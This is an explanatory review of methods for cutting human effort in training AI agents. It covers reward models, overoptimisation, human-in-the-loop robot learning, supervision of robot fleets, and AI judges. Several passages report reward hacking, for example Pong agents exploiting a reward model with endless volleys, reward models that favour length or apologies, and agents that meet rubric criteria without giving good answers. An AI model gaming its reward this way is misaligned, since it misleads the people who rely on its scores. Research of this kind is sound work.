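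If the person does choose A, training pushes the two totals slightly further apart. With a step size of 0.1, the probability rises from 73% to 74%. If the person chooses B, the model was further off and the correction is larger, taking the probability down to 70%. (The example changes the totals directly, whereas a real program changes the network's weights.)

Only the difference between the totals matters. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would leave the predictions for two clips of equal length unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. In a task that ends when the agent reaches the goal, this ambiguity can bring back the problem of dawdling.

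Christiano and colleagues introduced reward models in their present form. Others had already used comparisons to learn on small problems, but they made the method work with deep neural networks. They rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero and removed early endings from the tasks, since an ending can reveal something about the goal. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a single careless answer could not distort the model too much.

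People judged about 0.1% of the agents' behaviour, according to the conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues, which is consistent with the figure of less than 1% given earlier. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, although nobody had written a score for backflips.

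Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the agents did better than an ordinary learner because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agents never got past the first level, possibly because one- or two-second clips of the game are confusing to judge.

### Fifty trainers' models and a vote

Ji and Chen started from the agents that the 50 participants had already coached, fitted a separate reward model to each participant's comparisons, and, with no new trainers, trained the agents for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze.

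This individual version beat the original stand-in, which predicts raw scores, in all three tasks with the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the tests. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than the original in Find Treasure. Comparing nearby scores can correct for slow changes in a trainer's standard, but it can't help much when a trainer's scores are unreliable from one second to the next.

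In a second version, all 50 models vote on every pair. If 35 models rate A higher, 10 rate B higher and 5 rate them equally, the pair gets the label (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75 in favour of A. The program then trains one reward model on these labels. This version did best in every task, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward that experts designed by hand. Pooling everyone's comparisons worked relatively well in Bowling but less well in the mazes, where the trainers contradicted each other more.

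Voting among fifty people who each coach for ten minutes takes more than eight hours of human time per maze. The resulting model can train any number of agents on that task, so the hours are easier to justify for a company with many customers than for someone teaching one robot at home.

Neither study states outright whether the environment reward continued after the trainer left, but it probably did. In *GUIDE*, the trainer's feedback is added to the environment reward. The stand-in model takes over supplying that feedback, and its stated purpose is to keep the rewards from shifting when the trainer leaves.

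If so, the environment reward may have protected the agents from some of the stand-in's errors. In Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the highest possible praise is worth 1 point. Even an agent that received full praise at every step would only break even by wandering, so it would still gain by reaching the treasure. Without the environment reward, the same agent could collect up to 30 points in a 15-second episode by never finding the treasure. These studies therefore provide evidence that a stand-in can usefully add to a task's own score, but little evidence about whether it could replace that score.

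### How the ceiling moves into the model

With a model standing in for the trainer, the agent no longer runs out of feedback, so its performance ceiling depends on how accurate the model is. The model is usually most accurate for behaviour similar to what people judged. As the agent improves, it does things that were rare or absent in the training data, and the model's predictions become less reliable. Some are too high, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will learn the behaviour that receives them. These errors go uncorrected once the model is frozen.

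Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, the reward model captured only part of what makes a good game, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

This complicates the earlier advice to collect as much feedback as possible while the trainer is fresh, because a reward model also needs feedback from later, after the agent's behaviour has changed. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues gradually asked for fewer comparisons, so that the rate halved each time the total amount of training doubled but never reached zero.

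Most measurements of the problem come from language models, where the "action" is a written answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

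The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measure how far this moves the agent from its starting policy by

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the true gain follows the curve

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α reflects how well it tracks the truth near the starting point, and β how quickly its errors take over further out. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

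| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. In both cases, someone who sees only the reward model's score has no reason to stop at the peak.

Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation. Penalising the agent for moving away from its starting policy had about the same effect as stopping early. The 2,000 threshold comes from language models and shouldn't be assumed to apply to robots, since Christiano and colleagues got good results on robot tasks with 700 comparisons.

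The errors that agents exploit can be simple. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen only cases where longer answers were better, so it keeps rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

The problem persists with better models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on a reward model alone, the scores it gave kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually declined. Patterns the reward model favoured spread to most of the answers, and even to the written reasoning before them, which the reward model did not score. To correct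 this, they had a language model read samples of the agent's work during training and write penalties for whatever the reward model seemed to be rewarding by mistake. Agents could then train for longer and did better on the outside tests.

### What fresh labels add

Simply collecting more comparisons in advance raises the ceiling slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support. It grows roughly with

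√(min(log M, K))

where K is the distance the agent may move from its starting policy, on the same scale as d². A small K wastes information that the comparisons contain. If K is much larger than log M, the agent moves further than the comparisons can guide it, and risks overoptimisation.

If the agent can move as far as the data allows, the ceiling grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 5,000 to 10,000 would then raise the ceiling by about 4%, and going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 simulated comparisons, and the predicted curve closely fitted the best true scores. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Under either curve, the second week of labelling raises the ceiling much less than the first.

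That limit assumes somebody picks the pairs before seeing any results. Labels collected during training can do better, because they cover what the agent does now. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same performance as 200,000 collected beforehand. At 4 seconds per comparison, that is 22 hours of human time instead of 222. Part of the saving came from choosing informative pairs, but a version that picked pairs at random also did much better than collecting everything in advance.

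Asghari and colleagues project that the saving would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, an extrapolation well beyond their data. They also simulated their raters, using a reward model trained on real human choices. A simulated rater is always available for the next batch of 64, but a person would have to be on call throughout training.

A human trainer can more realistically come back a few times. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final true score by β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. The second round would add 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

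Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small language models and simulated labels, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round, much as one would expect from the formula. Training the reward model on all the old comparisons together with the new ones worked best.

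They also found that an overoptimised agent is hard to repair. Agents that continued from the previous round often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, while agents that restarted from the original policy in every round did best. A trainer who returns after a week to an agent with strange habits may therefore do better to restore an earlier copy than to coach the current one. The agent then has to repeat its practice, but that uses computer time, which is usually cheaper than the trainer's.

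### Hints about what to change

Another way to save human time is to get more information from each label. A trainer who says "bad" leaves the agent to work out what would have been better. A hint such as "more to the left" shows which way to adjust, and the trainer doesn't need to know exactly how far left or be able to steer the robot.

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a neural network φ(s,a) on such hints. For an action a in situation s, it predicts which way the trainer would want to change the action. The program applies the prediction repeatedly:

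a ← a + φ(s,a)

The process stops when the changes become very small or after a set number of rounds. Suppose a robot is about to walk straight ahead, but the best direction is 40 degrees to the left. If the network predicts a change of 20 degrees left, and then another 20, the robot ends up on the right course even though no one specified the angle.

This network replaces the trainer during practice by adjusting the agent's actions in every second episode, and it switches off after a fixed number of episodes. The agent learns from the environment reward the whole time, so the network influences which situations the agent experiences but, unlike a reward model, does not define success. A wrong hint wastes some practice, but the agent has no lasting incentive to exploit it. The method requires a task that supplies a score, even if only rarely.

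The researchers tested the method with simulated trainers on a billiards game and on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 hints cut the training needed by about a third, and good-or-bad ratings took five times as many labels to match that. The robot received a reward only for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, and ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress. It learned the task with 350 to 500 hints but needed almost ten times as many ratings. Demonstrations required only 50 to 100 labels in the walking task, probably because heading straight for the goal is easy to copy and works most of the time.

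In a final test, Schiavi and colleagues gave the hints themselves. For each hint, they chose whether the robot's direction was right or should turn clockwise or counterclockwise. They gave 500 hints in less than 40 minutes, or just under 5 seconds each. The robot trained in simulation and then crossed real obstacle courses with few collisions. The trainers were experts on the method, as in many coaching studies, and this test had no comparison group.

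Hints can also adjust a trained agent when its surroundings or its owner's wishes change. When the researchers rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 hints raised it to 82%. With a similar number of hints, the robot learned to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time.

The robot performed worse with larger corrections. In a new building with doorways and narrow corridors, it reached its goal 68% of the time before any hints. The rate fell to 65% with corrections of up to 60 degrees and to 61% with corrections of any size, where collisions also rose from 4% to 21%. A route planner that could turn the robot by any amount reached 93%, so large corrections would have helped if the network had learned the right ones.

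## Asking for human help only when it is worth most

A designer can keep the human trainer, rather than replace them with a model, and use their attention only when the agent can't manage alone. Most recent work on this idea involves people taking over control of robot arms. Researchers who train language models apply it by having a program choose which pairs of answers people should compare.

### Three ways to count human help

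"Fewer interventions" can mean fewer takeovers, fewer minutes spent steering, or fewer hours that a person has to stay available. Suppose a robot trains for two hours and a person takes over 60 times for 20 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total. A better method that needs only 15 takeovers of the same length cuts both the number of takeovers and the steering time by 75%. But if the person still has to watch the robot for mistakes, they work for two hours with either method, and the human-time formula H = E × L gives the same result for both.

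Robotics papers usually report the *human share*, the share of the robot's steps that a person controls. It depends on how long people steer, not how often they take over, and it falls when a run gets longer even if the amount of steering stays the same. It also leaves out work between attempts. If someone spends ten seconds putting the objects back after each of 300 attempts, those 50 minutes of work are not counted.

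### Who decides when help comes

In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the agent reaches. HG-DAgger, a later method based on it that Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the person decide when to step in. They watch the agent and take over when it is doing badly, and the agent learns to copy the corrections. This reduces the number of actions a person has to supply, but somebody still has to watch every attempt from start to finish.

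With ThriftyDAgger, from Ryan Hoque and colleagues (2021), the robot asks a person for help when a situation is new to it or when it is likely to fail at the task. To detect novelty, the program trains several copies of the policy and measures how much their chosen actions differ. To detect risk, it estimates the chance of finishing the task from the current position. The designer sets a budget, such as help on 10% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds to fit that budget. In principle, the person can do something else until the robot asks for help. But if the copies all choose the same wrong action, the robot won't ask unless the risk estimate catches the problem.

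A learned program can also take over the steering. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built one for what they consider the main cost of supervising a robot, which is that it often gets nowhere without being in any danger. The program estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and expects it to rise by at least ε per step. It then adds up the recent shortfalls:

R = (1 − V) × [(ε − ΔV₀) + γ(ε − ΔV₁) + γ²(ε − ΔV₂) + …]

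Here ΔV₀ is the latest change in V, ΔV₁ is the one before it, and so on. The factor γ gives older changes less weight. When R reaches a threshold, the program takes control. It searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and steers towards a position from which that earlier attempt went well.

In the following made-up example, ε is 0.02, γ is 0.9, the program looks back three steps, and the threshold is 0.03.

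| Situation | V | Last three changes in V, newest first | R | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck partway | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.033 | Yes |
| A single slip | 0.4 | −0.02, +0.02, +0.02 | 0.024 | No |
| Stuck near the end | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.005 | No |

The program ignores the slip, which is sensible because a robot often loses a little progress while it adjusts its grip. The last row is more worrying because, with these settings, a robot with its plug caught on the rim of the socket could stay there indefinitely. The factor 1 − V keeps the program from interrupting a robot that has nearly finished. A threshold of 0.005 would catch the stuck robot, but it would also make the program interrupt at every small slip.

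In tests on two tasks, the real trigger scored 0.88 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it missed about one in eight of the moments that called for help. Deng and colleagues accept that rare or unsafe failures still need human supervision.

### HIL-SERL: takeovers that become rarer

Many of the newer methods start from HIL-SERL. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, leave the timing of takeovers to the person, as in HG-DAgger, but their agent also learns from a reward and can therefore become better than the person correcting it. Training goes like this:

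1. The operator steers the robot to record about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A program trains a classifier to tell them apart, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The classifier then supplies the environment reward, which is 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot starts to practise. The learning program takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience.
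4. The operator watches, and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. The program stores each correction twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's experience.
5. As the robot improves, the operator takes over less often and more briefly, and eventually not at all.

Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that carry the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. These takeovers lead the agent to overestimate how good its position was before the operator stepped in, which makes training unstable. They found that short, specific corrections work better. An operator who tries to keep the number of takeovers low could therefore slow training.

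The trained agents succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of twelve tasks, which included inserting a memory card, fitting a panel to a car dashboard and passing an object from one arm to another. Eleven tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys took 6 hours. Agents that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for the trained agents. For most tasks, both groups learned from a similar number of demonstrations and corrections, so the difference comes mainly from the reward.

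Corrections mattered a great deal, but only for some tasks. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success dropped to 48% for the memory card task and to zero for the dashboard task, but the agent that flipped an object in a pan still succeeded every time. In another task, the robot cracks a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. The motion is far too fast for a person to correct, but the agent learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

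Training on all twelve tasks took nearly 24 hours in total, and an operator was on duty for most of it. Human interventions fell to zero by the end of the runs that Luo and colleagues plotted, but the operator still had to stay because no one could know in advance that the last half hour would be uneventful. In some tasks a script moved the robot back to its starting position, and in others, such as picking up a USB cable and plugging it in, the operator reset everything by hand.

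### What the 2026 gains amount to

Two methods from 2026 reportedly improve on HIL-SERL. E2HiL has 24.9% better success with 9.3% fewer interventions, and UniIntervene has 8.6% better success with 57% fewer. These look like opposite trade-offs partly because the results are reported in different units.

*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator decide when to take over and changes what the agent learns from the takeovers. Some corrections make the policy settle on one way of acting too early, while others hardly affect it. Before each update, the program estimates how much each stored action would narrow or widen the range of actions the policy tries. It then drops the 5% with the least effect and the 10% with the most. In one task, the robot had to touch a cube that could be in either of two places. The agent learned to reach one place after about 10,000 steps, kept exploring,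 and had learned to reach the other by 33,000. Most of the dropped actions come from human takeovers, so some of the operator's work goes unused.

On six tasks with one robot arm, E2HiL raised success from 66.7% to 84.2% (17.5 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms) and lowered the human share from 59.4% to 50.0% (9.4 points, or 16%). For four tasks on another arm, the researchers report a relative gain of 45% in success. Two more comparisons, against a different baseline, again give gains in percentage points. The headline figures of 24.9% and 9.3% match a simple average over all twelve comparisons. If that is where they come from, the 24.9% mixes percentage points with relative gains, which makes it much harder to interpret than the six-task results.

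UniIntervene reports both figures as relative changes. In absolute terms, average success over five tasks rose seven percentage points, from 81% to 88%, and the human share fell almost twenty, from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success could easily be luck, because each method had only 20 test attempts per task, or 100 in total. The drop in human share is more convincing, because it appeared in all five tasks and comes from three full training runs. However, the human share doesn't include the past takeovers that fill the program's memory, which people also had to perform.

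Other researchers try to get more out of each takeover. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When people correct the robot, it learns which parts of their corrections are consistent. For example, an operator may always lower the gripper by the same amount but vary its sideways position. The robot has to stay close to the corrections where they agree and is free to improve on them elsewhere. Average success was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method called RLT, and people controlled 30.5% of the steps rather than 49.0%. They still controlled 65% of the steps when the robot had to align a piece of cloth with a frame.

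*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each human takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot was about to take. The human action influences training less once the robot's own choice scores equally well.

HIL-SERL is the usual baseline, but its results vary widely between papers. Its success rate is 100% in the original study, 81% in the UniIntervene study and 66.7% on the six E2HiL tasks. The tasks, robots and training times differ, so headline gains are not a sound basis for ranking the new methods. The human share also depends on how readily the operator steps in. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the whiteboard-wiping task from the UniIntervene study on the same model of arm. HIL-SERL succeeded 85% of the time in both studies, but its human share was 30.5% in the first and 63.1% in the second. UniIntervene's human share was 10.9%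 in both, so it saved 64% of the steering relative to HIL-SERL in the first study and 83% in the second.

### Programs that do the correcting

Liu et al. propose AutoSERL so that nobody has to watch the robot constantly. It replaces the live corrector with a single recorded demonstration and a few rules. During training, the program compares the position of the robot's hand with a stretch of the demonstration that moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in that stretch, the program steers it back to within half a centimetre, unless the robot would have to go backwards.

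A second rule applies when the robot gets stuck near the object, meaning it has advanced less than half a centimetre along the demonstration in 20 steps. The program then moves it back to a safe point and replays the recorded movement from there. Once the agent completes an attempt with fewer than ten corrections, the program stops correcting it altogether. When Liu et al. left the corrections on in the drawer task, performance peaked and then got worse because the agent came to rely on them.

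AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of the six tasks. Training took 154 minutes in total, compared with 237 for HIL-SERL, and nearly all of the saving came from the three tasks in which the robot hangs up an object. A person still has to record the demonstration, choose the safe point and the point of contact, and judge whether each attempt succeeded. Liu et al. don't say who puts the objects back.

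One demonstration is not always enough. Lin and colleagues tried AutoSERL on five tasks. It succeeded 73.7% of the time, and people had to control 14.3% of the steps. In one attempt, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path but didn't reopen the gripper, so the robot reached the target without the ring.

UniIntervene++ has a wider choice of responses. At each decision point, a scheduling program picks one of three controllers. The first continues with the agent's own policy, the second steers the agent back to a successful demonstration, and the third follows a planned sequence of movements and gripper commands for the task. The third can also reopen the gripper and try again. The scheduler learns from experience which controller works best, and it receives a small penalty for choosing either form of help. It regularly lets the agent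 work alone for a while to check whether the agent still needs help. If the agent keeps up with the demonstration several times in a row, the scheduler makes these periods longer.

In the ring task, the agent controlled 36% of the running time early in training and 91% at the end, as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Across all five tasks, UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.7% of the time, six percentage points more than HIL-SERL, and people controlled 0.77% of the steps.

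| Method | Tasks | Compared with | Success rate | Human share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, E2HiL | 6 | HIL-SERL | 66.7% → 84.2% | 59.4% → 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, UniIntervene | 5 | HIL-SERL | 81% → 88% | 34.3% → 14.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, BEE | 4 (1 simulated) | RLT | 57.5% → 91.2% | 49.0% → 30.5% |
| Lin and colleagues, UniIntervene++ | 5 | HIL-SERL | 83.7% → 89.7% | 54.0% → 0.8% |

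The ring task took 131 minutes of training, the longest of the five. People controlled the robot for only 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds, but they still had to stay on duty to stop it if it did something unsafe, which happened mostly early in training.

The agent also got help from programs, which controlled about 55% of the steps during training. When Lin and colleagues removed the controller that follows a task plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Each new task needs such a plan and a way to recognise the objects involved. Some of the effort has probably moved from correcting the robot to preparing the program, but Lin and colleagues don't report how long the preparation took.

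### One person and several robots

Somebody who steers for 24 seconds in two hours could probably look after more than one robot. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Ryan Hoque and colleagues studied how to divide people's attention among a fleet of robots. Their program ranks the robots by how urgently each needs help and assigns the available people to the most urgent. They compared ranking rules by *return on human effort*, roughly the fleet's total reward per unit of human help. With 100 simulated robots, their best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

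Programs played the human supervisors in that simulation, and a program needs no time to work out what a robot has been doing. A person does. Suppose each robot works alone for A seconds and then needs B seconds of help, and the person needs s seconds to understand the situation first. The largest number of robots they can serve is

N = 1 + A / (B + s)

If each robot works alone for a minute and then needs ten seconds of help, a person who could switch between robots instantly would manage seven. A person who takes ten seconds to switch can manage four, and one who takes twenty can manage only three. Switching time limits the person more when takeovers are shorter, because it stays the same. Halving the help time to five seconds raises the limit from seven robots to thirteen for the person who switches instantly, but only from four to five for the person who takes ten seconds.

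The formula also assumes that the robots fail one at a time. If five robots each need help 14.6% of the time, as under UniIntervene, and their failures are independent, two or more will need it at once about 16% of the time. A robot that can stop and wait loses only time, but one holding something that slips or spills needs help right away, so the designer has to leave the person some spare capacity.

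Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people who supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The participants did better at both tasks when ThriftyDAgger decided when to call them than under the other rules. This is encouraging, but the study was small and the game was short and undemanding. ARMADA (2025), a newer system, runs several real robots side by side and calls a person when a program detects that one is failing.

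Having the program call the person avoids the vigilance problem, since nobody has to watch a robot that almost never fails. But the person then depends on the program to detect failures. If it misses one in eight, as the estimate for UniIntervene's trigger suggests, a supervisor with ten robots won't see most of the failures it misses.

### Choosing which answers people compare

People can compare a language model's answers at any time, without steering the model. The time this takes depends on how many pairs they label, so a program that picks the most useful pairs can save human time. A person's choice provides one bit of information on average if the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, but only 0.08 bits if it gives one answer a 99% chance.

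However, a reward model may predict 50% either because it hasn't learned which answer people prefer or because it has learned that they are evenly split, in which case another label teaches it almost nothing. To distinguish these cases, a program can train several reward models on the same data. If they all predict 50%, the pair is probably a toss-up. If half predict 10% and the other half predict 90%, a single label helps show which half is right. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound, specific to each problem, on the number of labels a program needs when it picks pairs well.

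Asghari and colleagues applied this idea using a reward model with several output heads, and used the disagreement among the heads to choose which answers to compare. They measured a tenfold reduction in the labels needed. By their own review, earlier methods of this type had achieved a two- to fivefold reduction. But the simulated rater that supplied the labels also judged the final answers, so the experiment measures how quickly the system learned to produce answers that this rater scores highly.

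The projected thousandfold saving would cut the number of labels needed from a billion to a million. At four seconds per label, that would reduce human time from 1.1 million hours to about 1,100. But a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the baseline received, so the projection is not yet a sound basis for a labelling budget.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured a smaller saving with a different method. Their program selects pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other, because such pairs are good training material even when the better answer is easy to guess. The resulting datasets produced comparable or better models with as little as a sixth of the labels.

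In contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs of answers to label. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a fixed number of labels from AI judges. They compared picking pairs at random with a method that first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The selective method didn't produce better answers, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

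Choosing the pairs did help the smallest Gemma model keep its general ability. When it trained on random pairs, it sometimes collapsed and lost much of that ability, and under one judge its scores on standard tests fell by about 10 percentage points on average. It had no such loss when it trained on chosen pairs. The stronger models rarely had this problem.

| Study | Compared with | Saving in labels | Basis |
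|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Labels collected in advance | More than 10 times | Measured, simulated rater |
| Asghari and colleagues, at a million labels | Labels collected in advance | 1,000 times | Extrapolated |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Fixed datasets | Up to 6 times | Measured |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from the current model | None | Measured, AI judges |

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current version of the model, and this alone accounts for a good part of what Asghari and colleagues gained over labels collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues also used a separate reward model and found that their own attempts without one were not competitive, whereas Oh and colleagues did not use one. Choosing pairs cleverly may save some labelling beyond what fresh labels already save, but the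 evidence for this is mixed.

Labels from a language model can cost less than well-chosen human labels and give better results. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares the two for programs that detect hate speech on TikTok, where people label single comments instead of comparing answers. One of the four programs tested had an F1 score of 0.703 when trained on 530 well-chosen human labels, which cost $44, and 0.726 when trained on the full set of human labels, which cost $316. It scored 0.771 when trained on 25,000 comments that a language model labelled for $29.

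## AI judges and feedback from ordinary use

In the TikTok study, a well-chosen human label cost about 8 cents and a label from a language model about a tenth of a cent. At that price, a designer without a patient trainer may turn to an AI judge, a model that evaluates the agent's behaviour in a person's place. The designer can also avoid employing a trainer by having the agent learn from the corrections, complaints and ratings of people who already use the system. This feedback costs nothing extra, but users are trying to get something done and have no particular reason to teach the agent well.

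### From a written instruction to a reward

Training on an AI's judgements became widely known through *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a chatbot to handle harmful requests safely without having people label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had the chatbot criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them. After training on the rewrites, the chatbot went through a second stage, which they called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):

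1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request.
2. The judge, also a language model, reads the request, both answers and one of the principles. It has to choose answer A or answer B.
3. The program reads off the probability the judge gave to each choice and rescales the two so that they add up to 1.
4. A reward model trains on these labels as it would on people's choices.
5. The chatbot practises against the reward model.

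Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest going to other words. Rescaling these two to sum to 1 gives answer A 75%. Because order affects the judge's choice, the same answer may get only 65% when the program swaps the two. The average is 70%, so under the Bradley–Terry model the reward model should learn a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two answers' scores. A single human choice doesn't show how close the decision was.

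Bai and colleagues replaced human labels with AI labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. They trained their reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons and 183,000 AI comparisons.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge score each answer during training. This worked better than their standard version. It also avoids one weakness of a frozen reward model, because the judge can assess the agent's current behavior.

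More recent systems often give the judge a checklist, or rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues score an answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a medical answer should tell the patient to seek urgent care (weight 5), ask about allergies (3) and avoid jargon (2). An answer that meets only the first and last criteria scores 0.7. A checklist makes each judgement easier, but an agent can learn to meet the criteria without giving a good answer, and the list may leave something out.

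Anthropic still uses the original idea. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution and said that its model Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

### Judging a robot from pictures

Judging a robot's behaviour requires visual input, so *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The only human input for a new task is a sentence describing the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

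The robot practises while the program stores camera images. Periodically, the program draws random pairs of images and asks the judge to describe each one and say whether one achieves the goal better. It then sends that analysis back to the judge and asks for a verdict of 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards the −1 pairs, updates the reward model with the rest, and rescores all the robot's stored experience. Asking for the analysis first gave better results than asking for a verdict directly on three of the four tasks where the researchers compared the two methods.

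There is a simpler approach that needs no comparisons. Some models turn both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, so a program can use the similarity between the image and the goal as the reward:

reward = (text · image) / (‖text‖ × ‖image‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports that the resulting reward is too coarse for handling objects. When tested on a recording of an expert doing the task, the reward only partly tracked the expert's progress. The paper concludes that such models need further training on human feedback. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents trained with similarity rewards solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart.

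Asking the judge for a score between 0 and 1 didn't work well either. In the drawer-opening task, the judge probably gave nearly every image a 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. Comparisons avoid this because one of two closed-looking drawers may still be slightly further open. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes back to having the judge rate single images, but with a few rating categories instead of a numerical score.

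Wang and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated tasks. On all but cloth folding, agents trained on the judge's labels did as well as or better than agents trained on labels computed from the simulator's own reward. The judge's labels worked better when the robot had to sweep a cube into a hole, perhaps because the simulator also rewarded the robot for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

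These results are impressive for one sentence of human work, though they were compared with a formula, not human labels. The tasks were also made easier to judge. The researchers made the robot arm invisible in three of them to focus the judge on the object, and a still image was enough to show success in all seven. A still image would not be enough for a task where the robot's movement matters, such as putting a glass on a table without slamming it down.

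The judges made more mistakes and abstained more often when the two images showed similar progress. This could become a problem late in training, when fewer pairs have an obvious winner and the robot mostly needs feedback on small differences. The judges were models from 2023 and early 2024. Current models should pick up finer detail, but they probably still find close comparisons harder.

### How AI labels compare with human ones

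Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, training some language models on human labels and others on AI labels to summarise texts and hold helpful conversations. People who compared the results liked both kinds about equally. When the goal was harmlessness, models trained on AI labels gave harmless answers 88% of the time, against 76% for those trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

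On summaries, the judge's labels matched the human ones about 78% of the time, but people also disagree with each other. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of chatbot comparisons, excluding ties, and that the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

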